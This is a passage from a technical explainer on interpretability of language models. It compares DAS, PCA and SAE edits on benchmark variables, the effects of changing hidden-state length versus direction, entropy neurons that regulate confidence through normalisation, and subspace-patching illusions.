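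| Variable and model | DAS | Entries | PCA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter, Gemma-2-2B | 88 / 94 | 82 / 99 | 78 / 98 | 70 / 89 |
| Answer letter, Llama-3.1-8B | 88 / 99 | 85 / 100 | 84 / 100 | 74 / 94 |
| Answer position, Gemma-2-2B | 76 / 88 | 63 / 80 | 64 / 81 | 54 / 70 |
| Answer position, Llama-3.1-8B | 74 / 84 | 69 / 82 | 72 / 83 | 55 / 67 |
| Carry, Gemma-2-2B | 31 / 35 | 33 / 43 | 32 / 44 | 32 / 44 |
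| Carry, Llama-3.1-8B | 54 / 65 | 47 / 58 | 37 / 56 | 38 / 55 |

PCA did much better here than in AxBench. It beat SAEs on both multiple-choice variables and was close to the raw entries in most rows. But the mask could include any components, however little variance they explained. The good scores therefore show that principal components can be useful building blocks, but not that the variable is in the first two, which are all that a scatter plot of PC1 and PC2 shows.

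All four methods worked less well on the carry. This could be because the methods failed to find it, or because the models don't add by carrying a one the way people do on paper. An edit can only work reliably if the researcher is roughly right about how the model computes the answer.

More flexible methods have since improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial gains from nonlinear methods in an open competition that used the benchmark. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) tested a method that describes the local geometry of different regions of the hidden-state space. The method beat PCA and SAEs by 3 to 16 percentage points on a task about facts such as a city's country. These gains suggest that a single set of straight axes can miss structure that a model uses.

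### Length and angle

To compare the effects of changing length and direction fairly, a researcher should move the hidden state the same distance in each case. For example, if a state of length 100 is moved 10 units, stretching it increases its length to 110 without changing its direction, while turning it at constant length rotates it by about 5.7 degrees.

RMSNorm cancels the stretch, except for a delayed effect in which later blocks' additions are about 9% smaller relative to the state. The turn moves the next block's input by 10% of its length, so it should do more damage in most cases.

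*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compared changes in the direction and length of hidden states in Pythia models, which use LayerNorm. When both changes moved the hidden states the same distance, changing direction damaged next-token prediction much more. Changing length did more damage to subject–verb agreement, reducing accuracy by 20.4%, compared with 1.6% for changing direction.

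The length of a change to a hidden state is also a poor guide to how much it will affect the output. In *SAE Reconstruction Errors Are (Empirically) Pathological*, Gurnee (2024) replaced GPT-2's hidden states with SAE reconstructions and, for comparison, with versions containing random errors of the same length. The SAE errors changed the next-token probabilities about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random errors did.

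Whether SAEs appear to lose something unusually important depends on how the random directions used for comparison are chosen. A direction chosen uniformly from hundreds of dimensions may be unlike any difference between real hidden states. When Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, used a random baseline that accounts for the distribution of real hidden states, the effect of the SAE errors no longer looked unusually large. Minder and colleagues built their baseline from differences between real hidden states for a similar reason.

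### Neurons that regulate confidence

A neuron, a single unit inside an MLP block, adds a fixed direction to the residual stream with a strength that depends on the input. Some neurons affect a model's output mainly by changing the length of the hidden state. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo et al., 2024) calls these entropy neurons.

The mechanism uses directions that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero. A vector that a neuron adds along one of these directions has almost no direct effect on the next-token scores. But it makes the hidden state longer, so the final normalisation layer divides everything by a larger number. This shrinks the part of the hidden state that determines the scores, which moves the scores closer together.

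For example, suppose the final hidden state has two perpendicular components, one of length 8 that affects the unembedding matrix's output and one of length 6 that does not. The total length is 10. If a neuron raises the second component's length to 15, the total becomes 17, and the first component's normalised length falls to 10/17 of its previous value. A score gap of 2 between two candidate tokens then falls to about 1.18. If these are the only candidates, the probability of the higher-scoring token drops from 88% to 76%, but it still ranks first.

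The measurements fit this account. The neurons that wrote most strongly into the ignored directions had the largest effects through the final LayerNorm. They changed the prediction's entropy considerably but had little effect on the ranking of tokens. Stolfo and colleagues found such neurons in GPT-2 and in the last layer of LLaMA-2-7B, which uses RMSNorm.

Entropy neurons are good evidence that a model can use scale despite normalisation, because they lengthen only one part of the hidden state. A plot of norms does not show whether one part grew or the whole state grew uniformly.

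Entropy neurons may be another explanation for the correlation between norm and output entropy that Zhang and colleagues reported in the last quarter of the layers. If these neurons lengthen the hidden state when the model is uncertain, norm and entropy will rise together whether or not the model is reasoning. One could test this by holding the neurons' activations at their averages and measuring the correlation again.

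### When an edit works for the wrong reason

An edit can produce exactly the predicted output without revealing how the model normally works. Makelov and colleagues described one way this can happen in 2023, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*

Suppose a hidden state has two entries, $(p, q)$. Entry $p$ is +1 when the correct answer is A and −1 when it is B, but later layers ignore it. Entry $q$ is always 0 on these inputs, but if it became positive, later layers would answer A. Now suppose a researcher chooses the direction halfway between the two axes,

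$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1, 1),$$

and copies the coordinate along $v$ from an A state, (1, 0), into a B state, (−1, 0). The coordinate rises by $\sqrt2$, which adds $\sqrt2\,v = (1, 1)$, so the B state becomes (0, 1). Entry $q$ is now positive, and the model answers A.

The difference between the two states comes entirely from $p$, which doesn't affect the output, and the edit's effect comes entirely from $q$, which is normally dormant. The edit therefore doesn't show that the model stores its answer along $v$, although it seems to. Copying the whole A state would give (1, 0) and leave the output unchanged. Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2, where copying the component along one direction in an MLP layer changed which name the model predicted, although copying the layer's full activation had little effect.

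In a 2024 reply, the developers of DAS argued that some intuitive and desirable explanations also count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, so the test would reject good explanations along with bad ones. They also attributed the illusions in the experiments to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. Both sides agreed that the examples were useful. The disagreement is partly about what an explanation should claim. An edit along $v$ controls the output, which may be enough for someone who wants to steer the model, but it does not identify the path the model uses without the edit.

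The risk is greatest for methods such as DAS that search for directions with a large effect on the output, because a dormant path can contribute to that effect. Centred PCA would not return $v$ in this example, because entry $q$ never varies and PC1 is therefore the $p$ axis. Copying the PC1 coordinate would correctly have no effect. The mean difference between A and B states also lies along $p$. But if a researcher fitted PCA to a wider range of texts, where $p$ and $q$ tend to rise together, PC1 could be close to $v$, and using that component on the original inputs could activate the dormant path. Checking whether $q$ stays within its usual range after the edit would reveal the problem in this example, but in a real model the researcher does not know in advance which direction to check.
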